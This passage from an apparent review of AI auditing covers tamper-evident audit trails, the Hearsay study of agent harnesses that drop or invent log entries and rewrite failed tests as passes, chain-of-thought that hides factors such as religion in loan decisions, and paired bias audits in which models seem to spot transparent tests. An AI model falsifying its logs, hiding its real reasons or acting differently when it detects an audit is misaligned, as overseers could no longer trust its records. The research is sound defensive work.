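In the clinical case, the vendor's entries would show what kinds of notes it used for training and whether it measured omitted follow-ups before release. The health system's entries would show when each unit began using a version, whether clinicians had to review the drafts, when the templates changed, and when someone last checked the notes for completeness.

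The patient safety office also wants to know how often clinicians accepted a draft almost unchanged. The framework calls for links between outputs and the decisions that follow them, so that reviewers can assess this kind of reliance. But the library's emitter for live services records only the request to the model and its reply, and clinicians handle the draft in other software. The health system would also have to make its patient-record software report each acceptance and edit.

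The paper stresses that even a complete trail records the order of events and not their causes. Suppose a template changed on 3 March and delays in follow-up became more common two weeks later. The template may have caused the delays, but the laboratory might have changed how it reports abnormal results in the same week. To separate the two explanations, investigators could run the old and new templates on the same consultations and count the missing recommendations. They would also have to read the patients' charts, because a clinician may have ordered a test that the draft left out. The trail makes the comparison feasible by identifying the exact versions to run.

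### Privacy in the log

Mortgage conversations and medical consultations contain details that do not belong in a permanent, widely read log. The framework therefore allows emitters to record fingerprints and redacted summaries, with references to fuller logs under stricter access controls. For a live service, the library records where the request went, how long the reply took, fingerprints of the request and reply, and optionally a short preview of the text.

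If a customer produces a transcript of the assistant's advice, the bank can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the trail. A match shows that the text is genuine, but a mismatch proves little because a single missing space can cause one. If no copy of the conversation survives, the fingerprint is useless because nobody can reconstruct the advice from it. The bank can therefore investigate a complaint properly only while it keeps its fuller log. Fingerprints also hide short texts poorly. If an assistant can only reply "eligible" or "not eligible", anyone can calculate both fingerprints and see which one matches.

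Bindschaedler and colleagues add encryption, with a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. However, anyone who obtains the key to a batch of events can read every event in it. Destroying the keys makes the contents unreadable but leaves the chain intact, which could help an organisation that has to erase personal data. The researchers do not claim that this would satisfy EU data protection law.

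Staff have privacy interests as well. A record of how quickly each clinician accepts a draft is useful evidence about oversight, but a manager could use it to rank clinicians by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs to justify surveillance of workers or users, and want all access to the logs to be legitimate, proportionate and open to audit. Their library does not deal with confidentiality, so an organisation that logs sensitive information would have to add its own access controls and encryption.

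### Signed pointers between companies

The clinical assistant's history is split between the vendor and the health system, and the vendor may be unwilling to hand over its training logs. For such cases, the framework proposes signed pointers. The vendor signs a statement of where its log is and which event in it is relevant, and adds a few harmless facts, such as the model version and the fingerprint of an evaluation report.

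The health system could store this pointer next to its own approval of the assistant. If the patient safety office suspects a year later that the vendor never tested for missing follow-ups, and the vendor produces its evaluation report, an auditor can check the fingerprint to confirm that this is the report from the time of the approval and not a better one substituted later. But the vendor could refuse to show the report or claim to have lost it, so the health system would need a contract that obliges the vendor to keep the report and show it to auditors.

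### Cost and use in practice

Ojewale and colleagues describe their library's overhead as modest but report no measurements. They present the library as a proof of concept that implements part of the architecture, not as a full governance platform.

Similar projects have measured how much time and storage hash-chained logging adds. Nakrani found that recording an event took about 22 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with 0.24 for adding it to an unprotected list. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the typical time per event rose from 20 to 48 microseconds and the storage from 272 to 512 bytes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, logged every update while further training LLaMA models on a dataset of film ratings, which added 3.4 milliseconds to each training step, a slowdown of 5.7%. Once a system is in use, a single reply from a model commonly takes tens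 of milliseconds or more, so the time added by the fingerprints is negligible.

These figures exclude the time staff spend writing up approvals and reading the results. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to generate millions of records, often from several connected components, and say auditors will need software to summarise them and pick out anomalies. They did not test their library with auditors. They leave to future research the questions of how auditors, developers and regulators would use such a trail, and whether people behave differently when they know one exists.

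## Whether an outsider can check an agent's log

Log entries that were false or missing from the start are a particular problem with agents, because the harness that runs an agent also writes its log. An auditor who arrives later may have no other evidence. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hearsay* whether such an auditor can check the log.

### What harnesses record

The researchers first inspected the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for coding, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. No framework kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log written by the software itself. One of those logs had a checksum, but the same software computed it.

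A language model did this inspection and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the work and also found no such record. Human reviewers checked some of the study's other verdicts but not this one. The sample excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

A hash chain would not have solved the problem. The researchers added one to the coding agent aider and made its harness falsify the log during the run. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it from the false record.

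Ordinary design choices can leave similar gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model to send just one, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent exactly as released, with GPT-5.5 as the model. Tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, though all 19 records looked complete. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

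### What readers noticed

A careful reader might still spot that something is wrong. To test this, the researchers had the five harnesses work on fourteen programming tasks, eight based on real production incidents and six on a standard set of software problems. No run lasted more than seven minutes. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 in the main set of 140 runs.

Three language models then read the logs one run at a time, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the code changes at the end. They had to name the fault the agent had worked on and say whether anyone had altered the log. To test the second, the researchers prepared altered copies of 115 logs, each with one entry removed, changed or added. They made the alterations carefully, so the results are weak evidence about how well readers detect clumsy ones. Human volunteers repeated both exercises, naming the fault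 from one log per task.

| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered log altered | Called a clean log altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The logs clearly helped with diagnosis, since the models identified the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. Their answers about tampering were much less useful. Gemini caught most of the altered logs but also flagged two in five of the clean ones. Suppose an auditor receives 100 logs, ten of them altered. At these rates, Gemini would flag about 46 logs, about 38 of them clean. Sonnet would flag about nine, roughly half of them clean, and would miss five of the altered ones.

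Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a log was faithful, Sonnet doubted 7 of the 14 logs from which the harness had dropped a reply and 5 of 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 logs with a dropped reply, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones.

The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and say whether anything besides the agent's own words supported them. Under a fixed rule, 69% of Sonnet's quotations, 41% of Gemini's and 48% of DeepSeek's had such support. The models claimed it more often, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points respectively, even though the rule was lenient and counted tool output that the harness itself had filed as support. An organisation that has a language model review its agents' logs should therefore not rely on the model's own account of how well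 its findings are supported.

### A second ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues propose that separate software keep a second record of each run. Any harness has to call the model and act on files and programs, so the researchers ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and recorded both kinds of activity. Their ledger, which the harness could not write to, held every request to the model, every reply, every program that ran and every file that changed.

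A script then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. An entry found only in the ledger meant that the harness had omitted something, and an entry found only in the log meant that someone had invented or changed it. The script needs a short rule for splitting each log format into entries, and a list of exempt text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

This comparison exposed all 28 of the logs that the harness had falsified as it ran. A harder test uses logs that nobody has yet written rules for, and the script can't compare them with the unaltered originals. The script flagged 109 of 115 altered logs from a second set of runs. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading these logs. The script flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals when it used only the exemptions named beforehand, and one when it used the full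 list.

They then fixed all the rules before running three of the harnesses another 84 times with GPT-5.5. The script reported 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent had in fact omitted those calls. The result is strong, but the sample is small. A script with a long-run false-alarm rate of about 3.5% could still produce no false alarms in 84 records, and a bank that checked thousands of runs a day would notice such a rate.

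Recording the model's traffic is not enough by itself. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result into a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the model's traffic contained the same false result as the log. The ledger also held the test program's exit code, which shows whether the program reported success or failure. Checking the exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

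The researchers also gave a model the script's rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. The original script missed 35 of 100 in the first round. The researchers then repaired it, and the new version caught all 50 in the second round. However, the stricter script wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

The scheme depends on an honest operator, because anyone who controls both the log and the ledger can falsify both. However, the model's provider may hold an independent copy of the model's traffic. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly.

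### Later tampering and false writing

The Agent Flight Recorder publishes fingerprints outside the operator's control. These protect against later tampering, but not against entries that were false when written. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, there is no entry to protect.

| What goes wrong | Harness's own hash chain | Fingerprints published outside | Second ledger |
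|---|---|---|---|
| Someone later edits one entry | Exposes it, unless the forger repairs the chain | Expose it | Usually exposes it |
| Someone later rewrites the whole log | Does not expose it | Expose it for the published part | Usually exposes it |
| The harness omits or invents an entry during the run | Does not expose it | Do not expose it | Usually exposes it |
| The operator falsifies both log and ledger during the run | Does not expose it | Do not expose it | Exposes it only if someone else holds a copy |

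The two methods work well together. A ledger also needs protection against later edits, so Dai and colleagues use a public service to timestamp theirs. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in secure hardware that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built such a system.

A stronger signature would not prove that a log is complete. Zhao shows this with a proof under a simple model in which a company may leave actions out of its agent's log but never invents any. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with approval, and the company logs both. Now suppose the agent also sends a third email without approval, and the company leaves it out. The two logs are identical, signatures included, so any method that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases. It therefore cannot confirm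 that every email had approval. It can still disprove that claim if the log contains a single unapproved email, provided that the record of approvals is complete.

### Lending and clinical agents

The *Hearsay* results come entirely from coding agents on short tasks, in a sandbox where the researchers could record every program and file. A lending or clinical agent acts mostly through systems that other people run, such as a credit bureau's database or a hospital's patient-record server. Those systems' records could serve as the second account. For example, if the log of the baker's loan application shows that the agent consulted the current lending policy, the bank's document store should show a matching request.

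In some fields, other systems already keep records that could be used to check an agent's log. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, proposes that ordinary software reconcile an agent's account of its trades with the broker's. A language model would then sort the results and draft findings, each citing its supporting records. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests clinical agents that read charts and order medication through requests to a health-record server. A hospital could log those requests at the server, although the benchmark does not test this.

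Comparing an agent's log with another system's log may not show whether the agent took an action. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a company's mail gateway shows four outgoing emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, its log may have lost an entry, or a member of staff may have used the account. Logs can also confuse one agent with another. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) found that the ledger of a clinical research pipeline could credit actions to the wrong agent until they introduced verified identities, though they ran the test without a language model.

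Approvals also need a record from a second system. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation before an email goes out, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. The confirmation shows only that something happened in the agent's own interface. A bank that wants to prove that a loan officer approved a decision should therefore record the approval in a system the agent does not control.

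*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each outside service sign a receipt for every call it receives and publish the receipt in encrypted form. A credit bureau, for example, could then vouch for the report it supplied. But an agent that never contacts the bureau generates no receipt, and services may collude with the operator. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to take part.

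A hospital's record server is independent of the agent's harness but not of the hospital, so a patient in a dispute with the hospital might reasonably want a copy held elsewhere. Many lending systems only write a recommendation, which no outside service receives, so the model provider's copy may be the only independent record of it. A full second ledger would also duplicate patients' or customers' private data. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the check needs, and limiting who can see them and how long they are kept.

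### Logged reasoning as evidence

A perfect ledger would show exactly what a model wrote, but not why it reached its decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in a log this text, called a chain of thought, looks like an explanation. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. An auditor also needs to know whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer.

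*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on loan, job and university applications. A language model suggested factors that might influence the decisions, such as gender or writing style, and produced pairs of applications that differed in one factor. The researchers looked for factors that had a statistically significant effect on decisions but that the model cited in at most 30% of the responses where its decision changed. Repeating a detail without using it as a reason did not count as citing it.

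They found such factors in all seven models. In one pair of loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other, and cited religion in neither. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often and usually did not give tone as a reason.

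When tested on a model that the researchers had instructed to be biased, the method found 85% of the biases they had told the model to hide and never flagged an openly stated bias as hidden. The 12.4% figure is uncertain because some of the loan decisions might have changed after any small edit, in which case religion was not the cause and the model had nothing to disclose. The rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor.

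In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions and counted how often 12 models with publicly available weights acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They also depend on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same responses.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as their political views, placing the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that followed the preference, every model's reasoning recorded the decision to do so less often when the clue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to name their sources did not reliably help. The experiment used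 questions of opinion, not loan or treatment decisions, but it is relevant to lending and clinical agents because they receive much of their information through tools.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete but still reflect part of how the model reached its answer. In tests mostly on small models, they replaced such reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to them. The result is a fair reason not to dismiss such reasoning altogether, but it is less reassuring in an audit, because the missing factor may be the one the law forbids. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a hidden rule determines a loan decision while the written reasoning cites the applicant's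 credit score and debts.

An auditor can still use logged reasoning to decide what to check. If the bank's system logged irregular income as its reason for recommending refusing the baker, the auditor can check whether her income was irregular. To find out whether self-employment also counted against her, the auditor has to change that detail and run the application again.

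## Paired tests of hiring, lending and triage decisions

A paired test makes that kind of change systematically. An auditor sends a system many applications that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. Investigators of housing discrimination have long used this method, sending matched pairs of testers to ask about the same home. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan described a version for hiring. They sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers and randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

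Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises the result as a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names within the same employer, then applies the same design to language models.

Models are easier to test than employers. An employer would notice two identical résumés, so field researchers have to vary the résumés and rely on random assignment. If a model keeps no memory between requests, auditors can submit the same résumé under forty different names. However, these tests measure only what the model recommends, not what an employer actually did, as a field experiment does.

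### Opposite verdicts from 2023 to 2026

Tests of language models have produced conflicting results about which groups the models favour. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists two earlier studies in which models favoured women and ethnic minorities and four in which models disadvantaged them. All six studies gave the model one application at a time.

One reason may be that the models changed. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with White names to a phone screen 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Developers' later training may have reversed an older bias, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend.

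Which gender a model favors can also depend on the task. In the same study, GPT-4o mini invited women 1.85 points more often than men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked the same model to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and its estimates for the male versions were $899 higher on average. All five models in that study gave men higher estimates. However, the male and female versions also described the candidate differently, for example as "technical" or "understanding". When the researchers used identical descriptions and told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models.

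An audit's conclusions about bias can also depend on how the prompts signal a user's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels across 14.8 million prompts. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some of these signals made it look more favourable to Black users, while others made it look less favourable.

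Lukk suspected that the format of the question affects the results, and gave 14 models requests for financial help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions below White claimants, and Black claimants did no better or worse than White claimants. If this reversal were general, an auditor could find bias in either direction depending on the format they chose.

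### One test in three domains

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each domain, they took twelve profiles without names from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark. The profiles were résumés, consumer credit files and descriptions of emergency patients. They presented each profile under 40 names, five for every combination of two genders and four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian), making 480 applications per domain.

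Five models judged the applications, two with publicly available weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three without (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). They rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision (to shortlist, approve or escalate) and ranked applications in bundles of four. The researchers switched off the models' written reasoning where they could. The main experiment used 29,970 model requests, and five follow-up experiments and a rerun of Lukk's aid requests brought the total to 40,726.

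The researchers planned 36 contrasts, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's, in each domain and format. With 36 tests at the usual 5% level, about two would be significant by chance even if the models were perfectly fair. They therefore applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings, and none of the contrasts was significant after it.

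Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, and both differences would have been significant if tested alone. A small ratings advantage for Black names, about half the size of the one in the aid study, is therefore plausible. It may depend on the models' settings, because the advantage in hiring almost vanished when the researchers let two of the models reason before answering. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the models shortlisted 56% of applications overall, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points.

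The main test, fixed in advance, was whether the difference between Black and White names in hiring would reverse between rating and ranking. It did not, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a reversal on its own. Black names were also an odd choice for this test, since Lukk had found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants but none for Black claimants. The other groups and domains showed no reversal either, though some of those estimates were even less precise.

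### Transparent and disguised bundles

In a transparent bundle, all four applications are identical except for the names, so the purpose of the test is easy to guess. In a disguised bundle, the applications also differ in quality. The researchers rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single bundle reveals the comparison, but an effect of the names would show up when the results from all the bundles are combined.

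They added two kinds of control. One kept the application the same except for a hobby or a swap between comparable neighbourhoods. The other, a placebo, used applications of different quality with names from a single group, so any apparent effect of the names had to be a false alarm. In a separate session, they showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for, first as a multiple-choice question and later as an open one.

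| Bundle | Applications | What else varies | Ties | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Identical | Race suggested by the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Irrelevant detail | Identical | Hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised | Different quality | Race suggested by the name | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | Different quality | Names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

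The models nearly always identified a transparent audit as an audit, and they gave all four applicants the same rank every time. An employer who relied on such a test would find no bias in any of these models. The multiple-choice question overstates how often the models detected the disguised audits, because they chose "fairness test" just as often for placebo bundles that did not test fairness. Answers to the open question suggest that the disguise worked.

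Lukk found a pattern that might suggest the models hide a preference once they notice a test. When transparent bundles differed only in race, the typical model split $10,000 equally among the claimants every time, but in disguised bundles it almost never did. The average gap between White and other claimants was $36 in transparent bundles and $121 in disguised ones. Models rarely split the money equally in transparent bundles that varied the cause of the claimant's need, so the equal treatment seemed specific to race and gender.

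The hobby bundles weaken that argument. The models also tied the applicants in those bundles, although hobbies are not a protected trait. The cause of someone's need, however, is arguably relevant to who should get help. It is also correct to rank equal applications equally. Vohra and Ravikiran cannot separate the two explanations, because identical applications and a recognisable test always occurred together in their bundles. Only the disguised bundles are therefore informative for measuring bias.

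In those bundles, a candidate's place on the list mattered about as much as any demographic trait. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference between these figures is within the margin of error, so the study does not establish that position matters more.

### What the null result excludes

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that there is none, because a small or noisy test may miss a real difference. An equivalence test can support the conclusion that any difference is too small to matter. Researchers choose a margin, meaning a difference large enough to matter, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the measured difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, they can reject a difference as large as the margin at the 5% level. Vohra and Ravikiran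 used margins of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions, which they took from the aid study.

Their first estimate for hiring rankings was too imprecise for this. After seeing it, they added 600 disguised bundles to the original 150 and disclosed the addition. The larger sample limits the difference to 0.052 positions, or one place gained or lost in about every 19 rankings.

| Decision | Difference in the aid study | Evidence from the new study | Difference of that size excluded? |
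|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring ratings | 0.090 points | At most 0.084 | Yes |
| Lending ratings | 0.090 points | 95% interval ends at 0.074 | Yes |
| Triage ratings | 0.090 points | 95% interval ends at 0.021 | Yes |
| Hiring rankings | 0.067 positions | At most 0.052 | Yes |
| Lending rankings | 0.067 positions | Could reliably detect only 0.132 or more | No |
| Triage rankings | 0.067 positions | Could reliably detect only 0.232 or more | No |

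The study rules out a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, but not in lending or triage. The hiring result is limited because the paper reports the bound for Black and White names, while the margin comes from the penalty for Asian claimants. The models could also give tied ranks, and a system that forces a strict order might behave differently.

The researchers also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The test therefore shows that the method can detect larger disparities, but not that it would have detected the ranking penalty in dispute, which is only about 0.06 standard deviations.

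Rerunning the original aid requests on the five new models produced differences in the same directions as before, but they were again too uncertain to rule out no difference. The aid requests themselves may therefore explain the reversal, as Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture.

### How many applications a test needs

Suppose an employer's system shortlists 56% of applicants, and a regulator wants to detect a gap of 2 percentage points between two groups. The regulator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists. If the two groups consist of different applicants, the usual approximation is:

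applications per group = 7.84 × 2 × 0.56 × 0.44 / 0.02² ≈ 9,660

The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false positive and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting the gap. The test needs about 19,320 applications in total. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many.

Most of these applications are needed because applicants differ in their qualifications, and those differences can hide a small effect of the name. In a paired test, both versions of an application have the same qualifications, so the differences cancel out. Only the discordant pairs, in which the system accepts one version and rejects the other, contribute to the measured gap:

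number of pairs = 7.84 × (share of discordant pairs − 0.02²) / 0.02²

Pairing reduces the number of applications needed by more when the system treats the two versions alike more often. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast accepted 58% of applications, close to the rate in this example, and 6.9% of its pairs were discordant. With that share of discordant pairs, the regulator would need about 1,350 pairs, or 2,700 applications, a seventh of the number needed without pairing. For Llama 3.1 8B, 15.2% of pairs were discordant, so the regulator would need almost 3,000 pairs. If the system's decisions on the two versions were as independent as its decisions on two random applicants, about 49% of pairs would be discordant and pairing would not reduce the number of applications needed.

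Reusing each application under many names reduces the number of decisions needed even further. In the yes-or-no hiring test, Vohra and Ravikiran had 600 decisions for each racial group and could reliably detect a gap of 0.47 percentage points. With 600 unrelated applicants per group, they could have reliably detected only gaps of about 8 points or more. But their test used just twelve different résumés, and its precision applies only to those. An employer with quite different applicants would need to test résumés like the ones it receives.

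### Rescoring a single decision

A paired test uses invented or altered applications to find an average difference. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method for examining real decisions one at a time. The auditor separates an applicant's legitimate qualifications from protected traits, such as sex or race, and their proxies (details that stand in for a protected trait). The method sets the traits and proxies to the values of the advantaged group, keeps the qualifications the same and runs the application through the system again. The change in the score measures the effect of the traits and proxies. If the decision also changes, the method flags it.

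In Barach's worked example, a candidate who scored 28.1 was rejected. With the protected details neutralised, the score rose to 66.3, enough to advance. The explanation attributes 9.8 points of the difference to the candidate's sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to only 21.5 of the 38 points, probably because the method estimates each share with a simplified linear copy of the scoring system. An applicant who received this explanation could rely more on the finding that the decision changed than on the breakdown.

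The "candidate" was a record from a US census dataset, and "advancing" meant earning more than $50,000. Barach tested the method on simple statistical models trained on that dataset and on the COMPAS data, not on a language model. In the census test, the decision changed for 8% of records, and 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that became acceptances. He reports that the method finds changed decisions far better than a review based on group membership, but this comparison is largely circular because he defines a changed decision by the same rescoring.

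Correcting every flagged decision reduced the disparity but did not remove it. The impact ratio, here women's selection rate divided by men's, rose from 0.08 to 0.45. The remaining gap came from supposedly neutral qualifications, such as education and working hours, that are related to sex. A decision that stays the same after rescoring may therefore still depend on an unlisted proxy.

An auditor testing a language model has to remove a trait from ordinary text, unless white-box access lets them try an activation edit inside the model. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model on 65 yes-or-no decisions, with and without the person's race and gender. They also told the models to answer as if they did not know these details, but this moved the answers further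 from those the models gave when the details were actually missing. An auditor therefore has to send the edited application in a fresh session rather than ask the model what it would have decided.

One rerun is not enough either, because a model can give different answers to the same request. In an invented example, an auditor submits the baker's original application and a version with "self-employed" changed to "salaried" 50 times each. The system recommends refusing the original 34 times and the salaried version 9 times. Self-employment clearly made refusal more likely. But the salaried version was sometimes refused too, so the auditor cannot be certain that self-employment caused the one refusal the baker received.

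Before the test starts, the auditor must also decide whether her irregular income is a legitimate sign of risk or a proxy for self-employment, because the test cannot settle that question. If the auditor evens out the income as well, refusals may fall further, but the bank could fairly object that the test has removed a real difference in risk.

### Answers for a regulator and for a rejected applicant

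| | Regulator | Rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Whether the system favours a group on average in the tested cases, and how large a difference the test can exclude | Whether people like her face a general disadvantage, but not whether it affected her |
| Rescoring one decision | Which real decisions deserve a closer look, provided the list of proxies is good | Whether the system would probably have decided differently without the listed details |

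Paired tests suit regulators, who usually have to judge a system as a whole. In the hypothetical test of the bank's system, the self-employed applicant received the worse recommendation in 41 of 300 pairs and the better one in none. That result would justify an order to correct the system, but the baker could learn little from it about their own application, because self-employment made no difference to the recommendation in the other 259 pairs.

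An average can also hide harm to individuals. If some applicants lose an interview because of their names and an equal number gain one, the average gap is zero. Rescoring can find those cases if the organisation's audit trail identifies the exact version to rerun. Neither the average gap nor rescoring shows whether an applicant deserved the job or the loan.

### Checks that a sound paired test needs

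The first check is that the paired texts differ only in the chosen detail. Christian and Mazor examined a widely used set of 9,450 prompts that a language model had written for a 2023 study by Tamkin and colleagues. They compared groups of prompts that should have differed only in race, and found other differences in 91% of the groups. In one scenario about military recruits aged 30, the text described Black, Asian and Hispanic men as "young" but White and Native American men as "not young". Auditors can avoid such differences by using a fixed template with a blank for the trait.

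Each group must also receive the same mix of applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether rewording the instructions changed the results, their schedule mistakenly paired Black names with weaker résumés. One new wording therefore appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the difference shrank to 0.01 once they compared the same résumés.

A test should use several names per group, since any single name may carry its own associations. Names can also suggest social class, and using more of them does not fix this. Morla and colleagues found that models' guesses about class followed their guesses about race, so a name-based test measures the response to race and class together. If real applications reveal identity in other ways, such as dialect or club memberships, the auditor should test those as well.

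The auditor then needs to know how often the system changes its decision when the request stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, repeated identical requests about invented patients and found that a clinical agent's actions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A raw count of changed decisions includes this inconsistency, so it is a poor measure of bias. Suppose a model approves an application 50% of the time under one name and 60% under another. On average, the two decisions will differ in 50% of pairs, but the model's inconsistency alone would produce differences in about 49%.

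Counting the discordant pairs in each direction is much more informative. In the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. GPT-oss-120b had twice as many discordant pairs, but they split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether a split is more uneven than chance would explain. It detects a clear bias in the first model and none in the second.

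Comparing more than two groups can also mislead. With six groups, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will be larger than the gap between two repeated runs, even if the system is fair, because there are more scores to choose from. Morla and colleagues calculate that it will be about 2.25 times as large. They discovered the problem after treating a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias in an earlier draft of their paper.

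Before collecting data, the auditor should specify the main comparison, the correction for multiple tests and the equivalence margin. Placebo comparisons show how often the method raises false alarms. Planted disparities show whether it can detect the effects in question, but only if the disparities are as small as those effects.

Finally, the test should use the format and settings of the real system, because these can change the results. If the employer ranks candidates side by side, the auditor should do the same, while disguising the comparison and rotating the candidates' positions. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain. None of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. But the share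 of responses that gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

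## Searching for hidden behaviour and editing the model's internals

A paired test can examine only a detail that the auditor has thought of changing. An auditor who does not suspect that the bank's system penalises applicants with a rural address will not write the pairs of applications that would reveal it. Some audits therefore begin without a list of suspected faults. The auditor receives a model and a set of tools, and must find out what, if anything, is wrong with the model.

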